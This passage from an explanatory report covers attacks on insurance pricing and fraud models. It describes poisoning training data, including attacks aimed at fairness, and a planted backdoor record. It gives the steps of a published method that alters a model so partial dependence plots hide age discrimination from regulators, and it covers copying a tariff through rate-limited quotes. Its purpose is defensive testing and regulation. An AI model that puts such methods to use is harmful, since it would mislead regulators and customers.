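In August 2025 Colorado's insurance regulator extended its rules on outside consumer data, and on models that use it, from life insurers to private motor and health insurers. The extended rules took effect in October, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Since July 2026 motor and health insurers have had to provide evidence of compliance on request.

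The rules also require insurers to describe their quantitative testing for unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from this requirement in their 2024 and 2025 reports because the Division had not yet adopted a rule on what the testing should involve. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a later version excuses motor and health insurers too, until the Division adopts a testing rule. Xin and colleagues report that under both a draft of the Colorado test and a New York circular letter, race could be inferred by methods such as BIFSG.

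An insurer in Colorado can therefore choose its own method for now. Even if the state adopts an annual test, the test would help against poisoning only if the insurer also ran it on its existing model before replacing that model.

### Running the test before and after retraining

The northern postcode has 200 drivers, who made 28 claims of £4,000 each, an average of £560 per driver. An attacker adds seven false claims of the same size to the training data. The retrained model charges northern drivers £700, and the gap between the groups doubles from £95 to £190.

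To find the cause, the insurer can restore the old multipliers one factor at a time. Restoring the age multipliers doesn't change the gap, but restoring the postcode multipliers brings it back to £95. The whole change in the gap therefore came through postcode, and the insurer can look for a matching change in claims.

The insurer has to look outside the training data, because that data contains the false claims. If an employee typed in the seven claims, the insurer's bank records would show only 28 payments. If a fraud ring filed them and collected the money, the bank records would show 35, and the insurer would have to reopen the claims.

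Comparing prices by segment before release would also catch a 25% rise in one postcode. A group test is more useful when an attacker spreads the false records thinly. Suppose she adds two false claims in each of forty postcodes like the northern one. The count in each postcode typically varies by about five a year by chance, so nobody would notice two more. Across all forty, she has added 80 claims to about 1,120, a total that typically varies by about 33 by chance. A test that pools the places where group B lives has a reasonable chance of detecting the difference.

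That advantage disappears when the tampering is unrelated to a protected group. The fifty invented policies that lowered one rating cell's premium by £80 affected 200 drivers in a portfolio of 100,000. If those drivers had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the gap between the groups would not change. Even if all 200 belonged to one group of 30,000, that group's average premium would fall by only 53p.

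A backdoor is harder still to find this way. Even if the tested customers included someone like the accountant in York, and the planted record made her prediction 15,000 too low, the average for her group of 400 would fall by less than 40.

An attacker can also improve the test result. Enough false claims in the southern postcode would raise its price to £560 as well, closing the gap. An insurer concerned only with fairness might welcome this.

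The gap can also move for harmless reasons. If a new broker brings in more group B customers and their share of the northern postcode rises from 80% to 90%, the blind price there rises to £580, although no driver has become riskier. An insurer may also raise its profit margin for customers who seldom shop around. Huang points out in *When algorithms set your premium* that markups can differ between groups even when prices are equal. A higher margin would raise premiums without a rise in claims, which is the pattern that looks suspicious. The insurer can avoid mistaking this for tampering by testing the predicted costs as well as the final prices. It should also use the same race estimates for both models, because an updated table of surnames could change the measured gap without changing anyone's premium.

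### Poisoning aimed at fairness

Most poisoners would change a group's prices as a side effect, but an attacker could make unfairness the goal. In the two-level problem described earlier, she would define *W* as the gap between two groups instead of the total error, then look for the records that widen it most. A rival might do this to get an insurer into trouble with its regulator.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) proposed an attack aimed at fairness in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. Mehrabi and colleagues (2020), who knew of no other work of this kind, added two attacks in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* and compared all three on three real datasets. One of the new attacks has a setting that controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. An attacker who gives up some unfairness to preserve accuracy may be harder to spot with the usual performance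 checks.

A proxy test should work best against attacks like these, because the attacker is trying to change the quantity it measures. But none of the research described here tested how often a proxy test detects false records planted in an insurer's data. The case for using one to detect poisoning is based on arithmetic like the examples above, which isn't enough to estimate how many false alarms a real insurer would get.

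Later research also looked at how an attacker could hide existing unfairness in a model. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) report in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that one study distorted the plots analysts use to explain a model by tampering with the data used to draw them. Their own attack alters the model instead of the data.

### A plot that hides the effect of age

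A partial dependence plot is meant to show how a model's prediction changes with one factor. To plot age, the analyst sets every customer's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for every other age. As a formula, with *n* customers:

PD(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*a*, other details of customer *i*)

Under American guidance, insurers that file rates based on tree models should include plots of each factor's effect, so regulators may rely on those plots.

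The weakness is that the calculation invents customers. Suppose a third of drivers are 20 and have held a licence for two years, a third are 40 with 20 years, and a third are 60 with 40 years. Setting everyone's age to 20 produces 20-year-olds who have been driving for 40 years. The model's output for such drivers affects the plot but no real premium. If the model charges 20-year-olds £600 and everyone else £450, somebody who wants a flat line at the average of £500 can choose the outputs for the invented drivers as follows:

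| Age in the plot | Price for real drivers of that age | Price for invented drivers of that age | Average shown in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £600 | £450 | £500 |
| 40 | £450 | £525 | £500 |
| 60 | £450 | £525 | £500 |

The plot now suggests that age makes no difference, although every real 20-year-old still pays £150 more than an older driver.

Xin and colleagues automated this on French motor insurance data from a 2017 pricing competition. After cleaning, they had 99,918 records, and they trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict the number of claims from 14 factors. They then built the altered model in these steps:

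1. Generate random combinations of the factors, 30 times as many as there are real records.
2. Train a neural network to tell the real records from the random ones.
3. Calculate the output that invented drivers of each age need to get for the plot to show the chosen line.
4. Return the original prediction when the network judges a record to be real, and the calculated output when it doesn't.

They chose vehicle value and driver's age, which had a correlation of about 0.92 with another factor. A second network classified invented records by which of the two plots they belonged to, so that one model could flatten both. On records held back from training, both plots became nearly flat, while the model kept almost all of its original predictions. The network sometimes misclassifies a real driver as an invented one, which changes that driver's prediction. Making it classify records as invented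 more readily generally gave flatter plots but altered more real predictions.

The attack works without strong correlations. In a simulation with six factors and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept about 92% of its predictions, though the false lines were somewhat curved. The researchers also produced a rising line for a factor that had no effect. But the factor has to be related to the others, and the required outputs can be absurd. If nine in ten of the drivers in the "age 20" calculation were realistic and paid £600, the model would have to quote the remaining tenth minus £400 to bring the average down to £500.

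Unlike a poisoner, whoever does this has to control the model. The researchers imagine an insurer misleading a regulator who can't inspect the code. A software supplier could mislead an insurer in the same way.

Their first remedy is to draw a line for each customer as well as the average. In the example above, every customer's line originally runs from £600 at age 20 to £450 at 40 and 60. After the change, the 60-year-old's line runs £450, £525, £450 at those ages, which no sensible tariff would produce. This works only if the analyst looks at all the lines. When Xin and colleagues plotted data on criminal offenders, the 10th and 90th percentile lines revealed much less of the tampering, and they warn that a more careful attacker might make the individual lines less conspicuous too.

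They also recommend checking which factors are correlated before trusting a plot, and fitting a simpler model to the predictions to see whether it disagrees with the plot. Where a complex model brings little benefit, they suggest using a GLM or a similarly readable model. Another option is to use the complex model only to find useful factors and interactions, then put those into the readable model.

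In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, Huang and Hooker advise above all against using the plots as evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. They recommend checking the model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands or places. This manipulation would hardly affect such a check, because it leaves nearly all real customers' predictions unchanged. In the example, an analyst who averaged the 20-year-olds' premiums would get £600.

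## What do laws and supervisors require, and how can an insurer test its defences?

From December 2027, EU law will require insurers to protect their life and health pricing models against data poisoning. The rule does not cover the motor pricing and fraud models in most of the examples so far. For those, insurers in Europe and the United States rely mainly on general insurance law and guidance on how it applies to AI. They have to work out for themselves how to test a defence.

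### Which models does EU law cover?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individual people in life and health insurance, but not motor or home pricing or the detection of fraudulent claims. The entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, adds that if EU law provides for a system to detect fraud in financial services, that system shouldn't count as high-risk.

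Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, inputs designed to fool a model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention model extraction, but it probably counts as an attack on confidentiality, because NIST classes it with attacks that obtain confidential information.

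The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. An insurer that builds its own health tariff is therefore a provider. It has to document how the model meets the requirements, and demonstrate this if the authorities ask. But Article 15 doesn't specify how many false records a model has to withstand, so it is unclear whether a model would comply if one false record could halve a predicted health cost, as happened in the Debeka experiment.

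These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarified the scope of the grace period for systems already in use by then. Broadly, the rules apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, although retraining is how false records get into a model.

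It is also unsettled whether the rules cover GLMs. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on life and health pricing. Hadjistyllis (2026) writes in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), that the guidelines will determine whether such pricing models fall within the Act. In July, the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, sent the Commission its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). GAMs are generalised additive models, a related type in which a factor's effect can follow a curve. AAE (2026) also wants to keep these methods out of the high-risk class, because they are well established and transparent.

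According to an American trade association's letter in the meeting papers of NAIC (2026), EIOPA concluded that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the structure of the model. That is largely true of poisoning, which depends on who can write the data. But a transparent model isn't necessarily safe, as the earlier examples of the rare make of car and the tariff copied in 21 quotes show. If the Commission excludes GLMs, a health insurer that prices with one would have no duty under Article 15 to protect it from either attack.

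### Guidance for motor pricing and fraud models

EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion doesn't bind insurers directly, but insurers must follow the laws it interprets. These include Solvency II, which governs insurers' capital and management, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT security in finance.

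According to DLA Piper (2025), the opinion calls for systems that can withstand threats such as data poisoning. Insurers should also monitor their systems with suitable metrics, test how the systems interact through APIs, and have continuity plans. An API test may come close to a test for model extraction, but checking that a quote interface works properly doesn't measure how much someone can learn from its answers.

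DORA also requires most insurers to test the IT systems behind critical functions at least once a year. A supervisor might expect these tests to cover the pricing system. But testing whether the system survives a break-in or a power cut wouldn't show whether fifty false policies can lower a premium.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) also has an application paper on AI. Such papers advise supervisors on applying existing principles and don't create new requirements.

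### What do American examiners ask?

In 2023 the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. The bulletin clarifies that existing insurance laws apply to AI and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. Roughly half the states have adopted it, and only Colorado has imposed new requirements through legislation, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

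The NAIC is also developing a framework for third-party data and models. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*, this work will probably lead regulators to expect more of insurers that buy such data and models, and insurers remain responsible for what they buy.

Twelve states have been trying out a questionnaire for examiners since March 2026. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, it isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. Some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately.

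Version 5.0, from August 2026, contains no question about data poisoning or model extraction, though each state can add its own. The closest questions leave large gaps:

| Examiners can ask | Why it matters for these attacks | What an insurer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which types of data a model uses, and which vendors supply them | Shows who could plant false records | Whether anyone checks the records |
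| How the insurer tests a model, and when it last did so | Could bring a poisoning test to light | Any test except one for accuracy or fairness |
| How the insurer protects consumers' data | Covers thefts like those from New York quote tools | Copying of the model itself |
| How the insurer tests and monitors vendors' models | Covers models the insurer didn't build | Who at the vendor can change the training data |

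The American Council of Life Insurers asked the NAIC to drop the exhibit on data sources, which it called burdensome and of limited regulatory value, but the NAIC kept it. This exhibit may be the most useful of the four for assessing poisoning risk, because it could show an examiner that many insurers depend on the same vendor.

In its introduction to the questionnaire, NAIC says insurers "must demonstrate" to regulators that their oversight is in place and working effectively. However, examiners don't have to use the questionnaire, and NAIC notes that its questions about an insurer's AI programme don't create new requirements. An insurer may therefore have to show that its oversight works but not have to test a model against planted records.

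Version 7.0, from November 2026, puts more weight on evidence. Examiners pair their questions with requests for documents so they can check what managers tell them, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). But they can leave out GLMs and other fixed formulas on the grounds that rate filings provide enough oversight. A filing may list every multiplier in a tariff, but it doesn't show whether the claims used to calculate them really happened.

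NAIC planned to propose this version for adoption at its mid-November meeting. The pilot has so far produced little public information about insurers' defences. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), from August, describes how states were using the questionnaire but gives no results.

### Planting marked records in a copy

An insurer can learn more by attacking a copy of its own system. For a poisoning test, it copies last year's training data and its usual checks on new records to computers not connected to the live system. A tester adds false records to the data and keeps a list of them that neither the checks nor the model can access.

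The insurer then trains one model on the original data, a second on the data with all the false records, and a third on the data that passed the checks. For each model, it notes the premium the attack was meant to change. It also notes what share of the false records the checks detected.

Take the rating cell with 200 policy-years, 20 claims and a premium of £480. The detection rates below are invented, on the assumption that a bigger batch is easier to notice:

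| Claim-free policies planted | Share detected | Premium without checks | Premium with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | £461 | £461 |
| 25 | 20% | £436 | £444 |
| 50 | 60% | £400 | £444 |
| 100 | 90% | £347 | £461 |

An insurer that planted only the batch of 100 would report that its checks caught 90% of the false records and that the premium fell by £19. It would miss that an attacker could get almost twice that reduction with a quarter as many policies.

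The insurer also has to run the checks on the original data to find out which genuine records they remove. If the checks reject two of the 20 genuine claims as suspicious, 18 claims in 198 policy-years remain and the premium is £444. This distorts the premium as much as 20 undetected false policies would.

The tester should try several kinds of attack, such as deleting claims, relabelling frauds as honest, and planting a single record like the accountant in York. She should also know how the checks work. Otherwise the checks may look better than they are, as the filters that Koh and colleagues tested did against older attacks.

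If the premium falls by £36, the insurer has found a real weakness and can estimate its cost, but if it doesn't fall, the insurer knows only that these records failed. Even if the checks caught all 20 of 20 separate batches, they might still miss up to about one similar batch in seven, at 95% confidence. Fifty records in one batch wouldn't count as fifty separate trials, because the checks would tend to catch or miss them together.

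The test can't detect false records that were already in the original data, since all three models learn from them. It also doesn't show whether a broker could insure fifty people who don't exist, unless the copy includes the checks on new applications. After the test, the insurer should compare its live training data with the last signed version, in case a planted record has got into the live data.

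### Copying the tariff under live limits

To test whether a rival could copy its pricing model, the insurer sets up a private version of its quote interface with the same rate limit, rounding and monitoring as the live one. The tester gets only what a rival would have, such as the quote form and any public rate filing. The insurer also replays ordinary shopping sessions, with personal details removed, because the tester's queries would be too easy to spot without other traffic.

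The tester's copy predicts premiums for a fixed set of customers at regular intervals. The insurer plots the copy's fidelity, measured as the share of premiums it predicts to within £1, against the number of quotes.

Suppose the tariff has ten age bands, eight postcode areas and five kinds of parking, as before. It only multiplies, except that the two youngest age bands have their own price level in each postcode. The tester doesn't know about the exception. Starting from an older driver, she works out the multipliers from 21 quotes, and her copy is right for 330 of the 400 combinations. She then checks the remaining 63 pairings of age and postcode in random order and corrects the copy wherever it is wrong. With one account and a limit of 20 quotes a day, she would typically get these results:

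| Quotes | Fidelity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 83% | 72 minutes |
| 42 | 88% | 26 hours |
| 63 | 94% | 52 hours |
| 84 | 100% | 77 hours |

If the monitoring system raises an alarm at the 60th quote, the copy is already right for about 93% of the combinations. The rate limit delays the tester by three days, but with five accounts she could request all 84 quotes at once. The insurer should therefore repeat the test with as many accounts as an attacker could plausibly afford.

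The result also depends on which customers the insurer uses to measure fidelity. The first copy is wrong for 70 of the 400 combinations, but if only 4% of real customers fall into those 70, it is right for 96% of customers after little more than an hour. A rival looking for common types of driver would care about the 96% figure.

If a tester can copy the model, so could somebody else with the same skill and information. A poor copy doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the tester may have chosen a poor method, and the choice of method made a large difference in Magara and colleagues' experiments. The test also can't show whether a rival has already copied the live tariff. To find that out, the insurer would have to search its query logs or compare the rival's prices with its own.

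For a fraud model, the tester should see only what a claimant sees, and each test claim should count as one query. The tester is unlikely to copy the full model. However, if the insurer investigates every claim above a fixed amount, and that amount is below £10,000, the tester could find it to within £100 in seven claims by halving the range each time. A fraudster could use that information, so the insurer should record the finding even if the overall fidelity is low.

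### Do insurers run such tests?

It is unclear how many insurers run either test. At NAIC's meeting in August 2026, a regulator asked Edin Imsirovic of AM Best whether insurers were starting to put their AI procedures in writing. He said he hadn't seen much documentation and had learned most of what he knew from conversations. AM Best has no official process for gathering this information, so his answer is one analyst's impression. NAIC did survey the companies in its pilot, but about their experience with the questionnaire.

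Imsirovic also told the regulators that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of control if it never leads to changes. By that standard, an insurer that runs these tests would also need to show what it changed afterwards, such as a lower cap on the weight given to any one broker's records or an alarm that goes off before the 60th quote.
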